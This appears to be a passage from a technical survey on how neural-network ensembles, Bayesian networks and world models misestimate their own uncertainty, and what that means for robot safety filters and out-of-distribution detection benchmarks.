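In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement tracks the error of such a world model over many steps. They used the recurrent state space model, the core of the Dreamer family of world models on which UNISafe is built. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task, they trained the model five times with different random seeds, along with five networks that predict the next latent state.

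For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, they ran the model forward 50 steps, ten times, without giving it any new images. They then converted the predicted latent states into body positions, ran the same actions in the simulator, and measured the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

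From familiar starting states, this distance grew over the 50 steps while the disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, the disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even though the imagined and actual positions kept moving apart. Berger and colleagues found this in both versions of the world model they tested.

The conversion into body positions is imperfect, but it is probably not the main reason the distance grows. When the model received a new image before each prediction, the same conversion gave positions that stayed accurate from familiar starting states. From unfamiliar starting states, the error was high at first and shrank as the model received more images.

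Berger and colleagues attribute the falling disagreement to an attractor effect. The model was trained mostly on common situations, so an imagined trajectory that starts in an unusual one drifts back to a common one. The networks were trained on many similar states, so their predictions agree there, even though the real system is in a different state. The simulated car's jump from a hazard zone to a safe spot in Seo and colleagues' world model is an abrupt version of the same error.

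The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the mismatch. It comes from two-dimensional plots of selected trajectories, which Berger and colleagues call qualitative and describe as observations rather than definitive findings. In the plots, when an ensemble that works directly with positions and speeds started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions instead became unstable and disagreement among its members stayed high, so a filter would have had a warning.

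Berger and colleagues also compared predicted with actual rewards from 1,000 random starting states per trained model. The model systematically overestimated the reward when it imagined trajectories without new images, but predicted the reward accurately when it received new images. They suggest the overestimate arises because the familiar regions are largely those where a trained controller does well. A model trained mostly on safe behavior might overestimate safety for the same reason, but they did not measure safety margins.

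This affects UNISafe less if the first step of a trajectory has high disagreement, because its value function still reflects that disagreement even when later steps look familiar. It has no such protection if disagreement is low from the start and the error builds up gradually. New camera images help during operation, since the filter then predicts only one step ahead. But UNISafe learns its value function entirely from imagined transitions, so errors in those transitions can make a dangerous state look safe before the robot starts operating.

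The experiment may understate the problem, because Berger and colleagues used the networks' disagreement to choose the unfamiliar starting states. This excludes any state that is new to the model but on which the networks agree. The researchers suspect that a better uncertainty score won't be enough and that the world model itself may have to change.

### Wrong models that are still safe

An inaccurate model can still keep a system safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study models that predict a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call such a model well-calibrated if the set always contains the true next state, however large the set is. This differs from the calibration of a classifier's confidence.

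Their safety argument uses a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraints and every next state possible under the model also has an allowed action in the zone. If the model is well-calibrated, the true next state is among the possible ones, so the system can always continue safely, even when the model's predictions are very imprecise.

UPSi's reachable sets have this property if Assumption 3 holds. They lose it in the example with an error of 0.05 per step, because the true state can be 1.5 away when the set extends only 1. Adding 0.05 to the radius at every step would restore it, but this requires a known bound on the bias, which the disagreement among the networks doesn't provide.

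A well-calibrated model is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A model that always overestimates a car's braking distance still keeps the car from hitting an obstacle ahead, even though its predicted range may never contain the true stopping point. The same error could be dangerous if another car is following closely.

Yang and colleagues also show how a pessimistic model can become more precise without losing its guarantee. The system explores its current feasible zone and records the true transitions there. It then discards every possible transition elsewhere that would require the dynamics to change faster than a known limit L. This may enlarge the zone, and the system repeats the process. For example, if L is 2 and one state-action pair leads to position 0, a pair at a distance of 1 from it must lead to a position between -2 and 2, so the model can drop all others. As with LoSBO,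 the guarantee fails without warning if L is too low, because the model may then drop the true transition.

A value of L that is too high is safe but can stop exploration. In a test with a simple moving object on a grid, the true limit was 1.73. With L set to 1.73 or 1.9, the method found the entire region that is safe under the true dynamics. With L set to 2, which is 16% above the true limit, the method found about 1% of that region. In a pendulum test, the method found about half of the safe region with the default settings.

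The algorithm explored without violating a constraint, as the theory predicts. However, Yang and colleagues built each initial model by drawing a ball around the true next state, which made it well-calibrated from the start. They also used small grids, where a computer can check every state and action. With a neural network trained on camera images, calibration isn't built in from the start, and a computer can't check every state and action.

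### A margin that grows with uncertainty

A safety filter with a perfect model of how a robot moves can still fail if a neural network incorrectly estimates the robot's position from sensor data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses this with a control barrier function, a measure of safety that is positive in safe states. The filter allows only actions that keep this measure from falling below zero, with an added margin for perception errors. The margin adapts to the epistemic uncertainty caused by unfamiliar sensor readings. The method requires neither the true state nor any information about how conditions have changed.

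An adjustable margin sacrifices less performance than a fixed margin or a filter that blocks every unfamiliar image. Suppose a camera network estimates that an obstacle is 5 metres away. With a familiar image, the margin might be 0.5 metres, so the filter assumes the obstacle could be as close as 4.5 metres. With an unfamiliar image, the margin might grow to 3 metres, so the filter would assume the obstacle could be as close as 2 metres and the robot would slow down much earlier.

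The method still depends on the uncertainty rising when the estimate is bad. If the obstacle is 2 metres away but the network estimates 5 metres with low uncertainty, the margin stays at 0.5 metres, and the filter lets the robot drive as if it had 4.5 metres of room.

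## Experiments on neural network ensembles and Bayesian networks

Several neural networks can agree on a wrong prediction. This is a problem for robot safety filters such as UPSi and UNISafe, which use agreement among networks as a sign that a prediction is reliable. Researchers have measured this failure in ensembles and Bayesian networks on problems with known answers.

### Where the disagreement comes from

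*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Different seeds usually lead to different final weights, so the networks' predictions can differ where the training data are consistent with more than one prediction.

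A bootstrap ensemble instead trains each network on a random resample of the data. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off a different random subset of its units for each prediction. A snapshot ensemble saves one network at several points late in training. A Bayesian neural network has a prior distribution over its weights, and its predictions use weights sampled from the posterior. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) runs a long simulation to sample from the posterior itself, which is more accurate but takes a great deal of computation.

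For numerical predictions, the usual epistemic score is the variance or standard deviation across networks. For classification, it is often the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two classes, entropy is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. If half of the networks predict a 90% probability of a hazard and half predict 10%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53 bits. If every network predicts a 1% probability, the score is zero, even if the hazard is present.

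### An error that all the networks share

Suppose the true value is 0 and five networks predict 1.12, 0.94, 1.05, 0.86 and 1.03. Their average is 1.00, and their standard deviation, which serves as the uncertainty score, is 0.10. The networks share a bias of 1, and each also has an individual deviation of about 0.1. The score measures only the individual deviations, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would accept this prediction even though its error is ten times the score.

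Adding networks doesn't help. The average of five such networks typically lies within 0.1/√5 ≈ 0.045 of the wrong value, and the average of 500 within 0.0045, while the score stays at about 0.1.

Several things shared by the networks can cause such a bias. If a situation is missing from the training data or mislabeled, every network learns from the same flawed data. The architecture influences what a network predicts outside the training data. The loss function determines which prediction counts as best. With squared error, for example, the best prediction can be to steer a car between two exits. Regularization, such as stopping the training early, pulls all the networks toward similar, overly simple functions. Using a new random seed changes none of this, and resampling changes the data slightly but can't add a situation that the original data lack.

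Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, show the effect of the architecture with a simple example. They trained eight networks on the energy between two atoms at ten distances. Beyond 0.45 nanometres, where there were no data, all eight departed from the true curve in much the same way. The direction of the error depended on their activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with tanh or sigmoid functions, which level off, underestimated the energy, while those with ReLU or CELU functions, which keep rising, overestimated it.

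When Kahle and Zipoli gave each unit a randomly chosen activation function, the predictions spread out more at long distances, but at short distances the networks still shared a bias toward slopes that were too shallow. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave the best result. Its uncertainty rose sharply on both sides of the data.

They also trained ensembles of eight networks on three larger systems and tested them on atomic configurations that often had higher energies than the training data. For each system, they looked for the multiple of the score that exceeds 90% of the errors. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the score, this multiple would be about 1.6.

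| System | Multiple of the score that exceeds 90% of the errors |
|---|---|
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 |
| Aluminium surface | 14 |

The benzene ensemble was well calibrated by this measure, but it used a different type of network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the molecule or the network made the difference. Kahle and Zipoli recommend calibrating the threshold on validation data. That compensates for a score that is too low by a constant factor, but some water configurations had a score of zero and a nonzero error, which no factor can correct. In the aluminium test at the highest temperature, predictions with scores above and below a given value had almost the same distribution of errors, so no threshold would have separated good predictions from bad ones.

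### Bias recorded as noise

Jiménez and colleagues studied shared bias with a generalized version of the squared-error identity:

expected loss = noise + generalized bias + generalized variance.

The noise is the loss from predicting with the true distribution. The generalized bias is the distance from the true distribution to the central prediction, the one closest on average to the fits from all possible datasets and seeds. The generalized variance is the average distance from the central prediction to the individual fits. For log-loss, the distance is the KL divergence. If every fit puts the probability of a hazard at 1% and the true probability is 50%, the noise is 0.69, the bias is 1.61 and the variance is 0. An epistemic score that estimates only the variance is therefore zero.

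They then fitted ensembles to artificial data with the true curve

f(x) = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³))

and noise with a standard deviation of x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve oscillates about seven and a half times and there is little noise. Further right, the curve is simple and the noise is strong. Each of ten networks predicted both an average and a noise variance. On the left side, regularization kept the networks from learning the oscillations. They agreed on a wrong curve, so the epistemic uncertainty was low, and they treated the oscillations they had missed as noise.

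This follows from the way such a network learns its variance. If f̂(x) is the predicted average and σ²(x) the true noise variance, then

expected learned variance = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²,

or noise variance plus squared bias. (The main text of the paper has y in place of f(x), which would count the noise twice, but the appendix gives the correct formula.) At x = 0.2, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. A network that predicts a flat 0 through oscillations between −1 and 1 has an average squared bias of 0.5, so it learns a noise standard deviation of about 0.7.

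The table shows averages over the test inputs for several methods. Jiménez and colleagues compare the bias with the reported epistemic variance, but the variance is in squared units, so the comparison makes the shortfall look larger than it is. The table therefore gives the square root of the average variance.

| Method | Epistemic score, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Epistemic score, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
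|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| HMC | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

For the first three methods, the estimated uncertainty was lower than the average bias at both sample sizes. The problem is probably worse on the left side than on average, because most inputs lie on the right. HMC and the Laplace approximation gave much higher uncertainty scores, but Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the function. A filter that used those scores would defer almost everywhere.

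Jiménez and colleagues also used records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips to measure how much of the variance an ensemble misses when all its networks are trained on the same data. They split the records into 100 separate datasets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The variance across all 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seeds and the rest from the data. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of the total. A bootstrap ensemble, which is supposed to capture variation in the data, gave 0.0082.

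Jiménez and colleagues recommend that safety-critical uses check the bias on held-out data and treat the epistemic score as a lower bound. The bias check is sound when the held-out data resemble the cases the filter will face. But the score isn't a lower bound for every method, since HMC's variance estimate on the taxi data was nearly nine times the measured variance.

### A test of the reported spread

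*Can we trust our models?* gives a testable condition under which users can trust the reported spread. The ensemble must be epistemically calibrated, which means that when inputs are grouped by the set of predictions the networks give, the event occurs in each group as often as the average prediction implies.

Suppose five networks give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.02. If the event actually occurs in a share r of such cases, the average squared distance between r and the five predictions is

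0.02 + (r − 0.8)².

This equals the reported variance if r is 0.8, but it is 0.11 if r is 0.5. The proposed test sorts held-out cases into groups with similar predictions and compares the two quantities in each group.

Bayesian logistic regression assumes a straight boundary between classes. It passed the test almost perfectly on two overlapping Gaussian clusters, where that assumption is right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it did worse than every other method designed to report a variance except random forests. Monte Carlo dropout was among the better methods. The test can therefore show that a model's assumptions don't suit the data.

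An ensemble can pass a local calibration test and still be wrong about single inputs, which a safety filter has to judge. Local calibration is measured over groups of cases with the same predictions, so errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose a hazard is present in 2% of cases and every network predicts 2% for every input. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated in this sense and its variance is zero, even for an input where the hazard is certain. The bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe concerns a single input, so it doesn't contradict the calibration result, as *Can we trust our models?* acknowledges.

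The test also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and needs held-out cases that resemble future ones. If the predictions of ten networks are each divided into ten intervals, there are ten billion possible combinations, and most would contain no cases. The test therefore has to use coarser groups, although the paper reports satisfactory results with a small number of groups.

### Stretching and compressing carbon

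The experiments so far mostly compare separate sets of familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead tests cases step by step further from the training data. It studies interatomic potentials, which are fast models trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy and forces in a group of atoms. The data contained 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite, and one- or two-layer graphene.

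Kurniawan and colleagues built four ensembles of 100 models each, one using bootstrap samples, one dropout, one random starting weights and one snapshots. On held-out arrangements of atoms, all four predicted the energy with a typical error of 6 to 9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and their average uncertainty scores were mostly similar in size to their average errors. The bootstrap scores tracked individual errors best but were often too low. The researchers suspect the scores were low because many training examples came from the same simulations and resembled one another, so resampling changed little.

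The researchers then stretched and compressed the crystals in the model and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were accurate near the atoms' natural spacing, but the error grew quickly further away. The uncertainty rose modestly at first, more slowly than the error, and then leveled off or fell while the error kept growing. The fall became visible only when they changed the spacing by up to 20%.

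Graphene, for example, has a natural lattice spacing of about 2.46 ångströms. The bootstrap ensemble's uncertainty was relatively high at 2.3 ångströms but lower at 2.0, where the error was larger. A filter with a threshold between these two uncertainties would reject the mild compression and accept the severe one.

The predictions for diamond failed much sooner, with most of the true energies outside the predicted range even within 10% of the natural spacing. When the researchers stretched the crystal, the predicted energy flattened out while the true energy rose. The training data included diamond, but the atomic surroundings in these tests barely overlapped with those in training.

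Uncertainty fell or leveled off in all four ensembles. Kurniawan and colleagues also tested SchNet, a graph neural network, which represents atoms as connected nodes. Its uncertainty was again too low outside the training range, and in some cases it leveled off as the crystal moved further from the data. The problem is therefore not specific to one architecture.

They tested whether the tanh activation function could explain the fall. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, so far from the data many units might get stuck near these limits and stop responding to changes in the input. The outputs of the last hidden layer were close to the limits at 2.0 ångströms and more spread out at 2.3. But they were also close to the limits near the natural spacing, where the model had plenty of data, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

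Raising the share of units that dropout switches off widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond, bringing it closer to the actual errors, but barely changed the error or the uncertainty for compressed diamond. With 80% of the units off, the network predicted a nearly constant energy and had lost much of its ability to learn. Kurniawan and colleagues also suggest that, so far from the data, the networks may have too little information to produce meaningfully different predictions, but they did not test this.

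### Larger networks that disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks can have lower epistemic uncertainty, even though they can fit the same data in more ways and an ensemble of them might therefore be expected to disagree more. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with dropout, while varying the number of units and training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they had expected it to peak. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole.

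The large networks were at least as accurate as the small ones, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In the hole, unfamiliar images even received lower scores on average than familiar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why.

Kirsch (2024) offers averaging as an explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. If individual networks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages of groups of 25 networks have a standard deviation of 0.02. Comparing the averages of ten such groups therefore gives an uncertainty score of 0.02, but averaging does not reduce a bias of 1 that all the networks share. Kirsch confirmed the effect with 24 image classifiers, comparing them first individually and then in increasingly large groups, up to two groups of 12. Disagreement about unfamiliar images fell as the groups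 grew.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network already works like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on MNIST, choosing them to be accurate but as different from one another as possible. Their disagreement came close to that of a normal ensemble. This shows that the wide network contains parts that can disagree, but Kirsch selected the parts for their differences, which makes some disagreement unsurprising. Kirsch cautions that the result does not prove the explanation.

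The score can fall without becoming less informative. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks disagreed less about both digits and pictures of clothing, yet their scores separated the two slightly better. A filter would still need a new threshold, because one chosen for a narrower network would let too much through.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a related result for random feature models, which are networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, so that only the output layer learns. If each model has more hidden units than training examples and little or no regularization, the average of infinitely many models equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance across models is therefore the expected squared difference between the predictions of a model of the chosen width and those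 of the infinitely wide one. It measures the effect of making the network wider and doesn't include any error the infinitely wide model makes.

In the special case where the hidden units' outputs behave like independent Gaussian variables, the formula is

variance at x = (GP posterior variance at x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of hidden units, N the number of training examples and ‖h‖ the RKHS norm of the infinitely wide model. Here the score does rise and fall across inputs as a GP's would. But with 100 training examples, going from 200 to 2,000 hidden units reduces the variance by a factor of about 19, without any new information about the world. With ordinary ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that even the shape of the variance could differ substantially from a GP's.

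Disagreement within an ensemble also depends on the networks' starting weights. Kirsch refers to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights, but this holds only if they also start with the same output, such as zero. Otherwise some of the random initial function remains after training, especially away from the data, and the networks continue to disagree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves theorems for both situations. If the training objective fully determines the predictor, disagreement collapses below the epistemic uncertainty. If it doesn't, as when networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, disagreement is leftover noise from the starting weights, on a scale set by the training procedure. A designer could then change the uncertainty score by changing a training setting, without any new evidence. Special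 training procedures that draw the starting weights from a prior and tie the networks to them can turn an ensemble into posterior samples, but standard deep ensembles don't use these procedures.

Newer experiments suggest that the collapse depends on the type of network and on what is measured. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that graph neural networks with different weights computed nearly the same function, even at standard sizes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shows up as disagreement in an ensemble and a part that doesn't, and finds that the visible share grows with scale. Overall disagreement can still fall, because both parts shrink. The larger visible share is encouraging for large language models, but a filter with a fixed threshold responds to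 the absolute score.

### What exact Bayesian inference would report

Exact inference would solve the trouble with ensembles if its only cause were a poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) tested this in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, using infinitely wide networks. With a suitable prior on the weights, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, and its posterior for regression can be calculated exactly. The architecture and the prior determine the process's kernel.

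They begin with a thought experiment in which a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input, and the data come from one of them. Once the data have identified the right function, no uncertainty remains at any input, even one unlike the data. The inference is flawless, but the uncertainty score cannot identify unfamiliar inputs. The certainty is justified only if one of the two functions is correct at every input.

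A real architecture can impose a similar restriction. For positive x, a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that units normally add to their inputs, can only represent a straight line through the origin, because each unit's output is proportional to x. After one noise-free observation of 1 at x = 1, the exact posterior predicts 3 at x = 3 with no uncertainty. If the true function is x², the correct value is 9. Bias terms allow more functions, but the architecture and the prior still determine how the network can behave away from the data.

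Henning and colleagues calculated exact posteriors for data in two clusters. With a squared exponential kernel, the uncertainty was low near the data points and high elsewhere. This kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, and the correlation between two inputs falls with distance, so each observation reduces the uncertainty mainly around itself. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, the uncertainty followed the data much less closely. This kernel's prior variance differs between inputs, and they found no clear relation between its values and distance.

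They also used HMC to sample from the posteriors of networks of ordinary width. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite networks. The problem therefore seems to lie in the prior implied by the architecture, and a better approximation of the posterior would reproduce the problem. All these tests used problems with few dimensions to limit the computation needed, so they don't show how severe the effect is for images.

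This does not contradict Kahle and Zipoli's good result with HMC. They used a network with only one input and a very broad prior on its weights (variance 1,000), so the posterior could contain many different curves beyond the ten data points. Better inference helps only if the prior includes such alternatives.

Henning and colleagues suggest choosing the architecture and the prior on the weights so that the network behaves more like a GP with a suitable kernel. This could make the uncertainty increase with distance from the data, but the designer then has to choose the kernel and its length scale. If the length scale is too long, the GP will be too certain between the data points, and so will a Bayesian network designed to imitate it.

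## Benchmarks of out-of-distribution detection

A network's uncertainty away from its training data depends on its architecture and prior, so researchers test whether the uncertainty rises there. The standard test is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, like a photograph of a dog given to a network trained only on vehicles. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the usual argument that epistemic uncertainty should be highest on OOD inputs and that any method that estimates it is therefore also an OOD detector.

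### How the benchmarks work

Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then compute its uncertainty scores for new images from that dataset and for images from other datasets. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a common version of this test, OpenOOD, with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as training data. The near-OOD data are two datasets of similar photographs with other classes. The far-OOD data are house numbers and pictures of places, which look less like the training images.

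Benchmarks usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

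The reliability of a benchmark result depends on which data are chosen as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "OOD" set contained a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### From a ranking to missed inputs

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a filter uses only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, therefore warns against choosing a detector by AUROC alone. Seo and colleagues set their threshold so that a chosen share of familiar inputs passes. With a threshold set this way, silent failures come from the OOD inputs that score below it.

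AUROC is a poor guide to the share of OOD inputs a detector misses at a fixed false-alarm rate. For example, a detector that scores 70% of OOD inputs above every familiar input and the other 30% below all of them has an AUROC of 0.70. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it misses 30% of OOD inputs. If a second detector's scores for familiar and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the OOD mean is 1.29 standard deviations higher, its AUROC is 0.82, but it misses 64% of OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

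For scores like the second detector's, there is a simple conversion. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and share missed at 5% false alarms = Φ(1.645 − d).

Real scores are not exactly normal, but the conversion can come close. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.935 for a text detector. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassifies 29.6% of the other group, compared with the 31% that the conversion gives.

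A filter also meets shifts that nobody chose in advance, and a benchmark gives the miss rate only for the OOD datasets it includes.

### Which label fits, and whether any does

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better metric or score will not solve the problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell the known classes apart, so its uncertainty reflects which known label fits best, not whether any known label fits. In one experiment, a small network that had learned to distinguish automobiles from trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence was about the same for dogs as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

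Familiar inputs can also cause high uncertainty. Li and colleagues used ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar images. Uncertainty distinguished these ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were so confident on images of striped textures that detection was close to chance. A filter would reject many of the ambiguous photographs and accept nearly all the striped textures.

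Li and colleagues also directly measured how many OOD images went undetected, using 14 networks and three OOD datasets (new object classes, textures, and wild plants and animals). They set the threshold on the maximum softmax probability so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images passed too. With three other scores computed from the networks' outputs, more than 60% passed.

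Suppose a filter with these rates checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. It accepts 66 or 67 of the OOD images and stops the rest. It also stops 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, which is about 15 false alarms for every OOD image it catches.

Missing an OOD input is not always a mistake, however. If the input belongs to a new class, every label the classifier can give is wrong, but an input from a new source can still be labelled correctly. Li and colleagues tested a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. At the same false-alarm rate, it missed at least 95% of the sentence pairs taken from image captions, a source that was not in its training data. But the task and the possible answers were the same for these pairs, so the network may well have classified many of them correctly. A filter that stopped everything from a new source would block those correct answers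 too.

### Features that do not separate new classes

Some detectors ignore the predicted label and use the network's features, the numbers computed by its last hidden layer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the center of the nearest class, relative to how much features vary within a class. This can work only if out-of-distribution inputs have different features from in-distribution inputs.

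Li and colleagues demonstrated this failure with a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because it did not need to separate cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. By the conversion above, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about 93% of the dogs, compared with 95% for a filter that stopped 5% of images at random.

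A network with only three classes is an extreme case, because it needs few detailed features to tell them apart. Li and colleagues therefore also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate familiar from OOD images, then tested it on other images from the same datasets. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on examples of the shift, which a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets.

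The oracle experiment is good evidence that the features lack some of the necessary information or make it hard to extract. Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, and the Mahalanobis distance is itself nonlinear.

Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to keep only the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped to detect new object classes made it harder to detect textures, plants and animals. A designer would have to know the shift in advance to choose the right directions.

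### What happens as the training data grow

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to reflect ignorance instead of ambiguity between labels, cannot be used to determine whether an input is OOD. They use a thought experiment much like Henning and colleagues' example with two functions. With unlimited training data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the network's parameters, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including on OOD inputs.

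In one experiment, researchers trained a new last layer on the features of an ImageNet network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, until it was about as good as with a single setting of the weights.

The thought experiment assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the parameters. This holds for a last layer with a fixed number of weights, but not for every model. For example, a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel stays uncertain away from its data no matter how many observations it has.

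Scores can also shrink without making the ranking worse. For the straight line fitted to a parabola, the score at x = 3 is 5.3 times the score at x = 0 with either 100 or 10,000 examples. An AUROC based on these scores would not change, but a filter with a fixed threshold would start to accept x = 3 as the scores shrank. The ranking in Li and colleagues' experiment probably got worse because they used the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction. This score also reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which is the only uncertainty left once the posterior has narrowed.

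### Training on outliers, larger networks and models of the inputs

Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes confident predictions on them. Li and colleagues applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network and found that it improved detection on most datasets with new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the photographs used as outliers. The method also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the ten known classes.

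Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The method works if the designer can collect examples that resemble the OOD inputs the filter will receive.

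Larger networks with more varied training data do better, but improvement is slow. On new object classes, a standard 50-layer network using the maximum softmax probability missed 77% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The largest network in the comparison, trained on internet-scale data, missed 56% with the same score and 45% with the best of the four scores. Even for this network, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. Larger networks in an ensemble may also disagree less with each other, which lowers the ensemble's score relative to a fixed threshold.

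Some of the apparent gains from scale may come from test classes leaking into the training data. Several of the best networks were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which was also the source of the "new" object classes. These networks had a much higher AUROC than others with similar accuracy. For the same reason, a network trained on much of the internet may do well on a public benchmark but not on an object missing from its training data.

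Another approach drops the classifier and models the probability of the inputs. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why this can also fail. Suppose familiar and OOD values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives low probability to values far from 0 in either direction, and flagging improbable values gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with a mean far below 0 fits the familiar values badly, but it flags high values first, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. The best rule therefore depends on the OOD distribution as well as the familiar one. In practice, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures.

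### Ensembles and credal sets in the *probly* benchmark

Li and colleagues also criticize ensembles, but their experiment on epistemic uncertainty used a Laplace approximation. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package and a benchmark of 23 uncertainty methods, which provides the most extensive recent evidence on ensembles. The ImageNet tests used a 50-layer network, two near-OOD datasets of objects outside the 1,000 classes, and two far-OOD datasets, one of textures and one of plants and animals.

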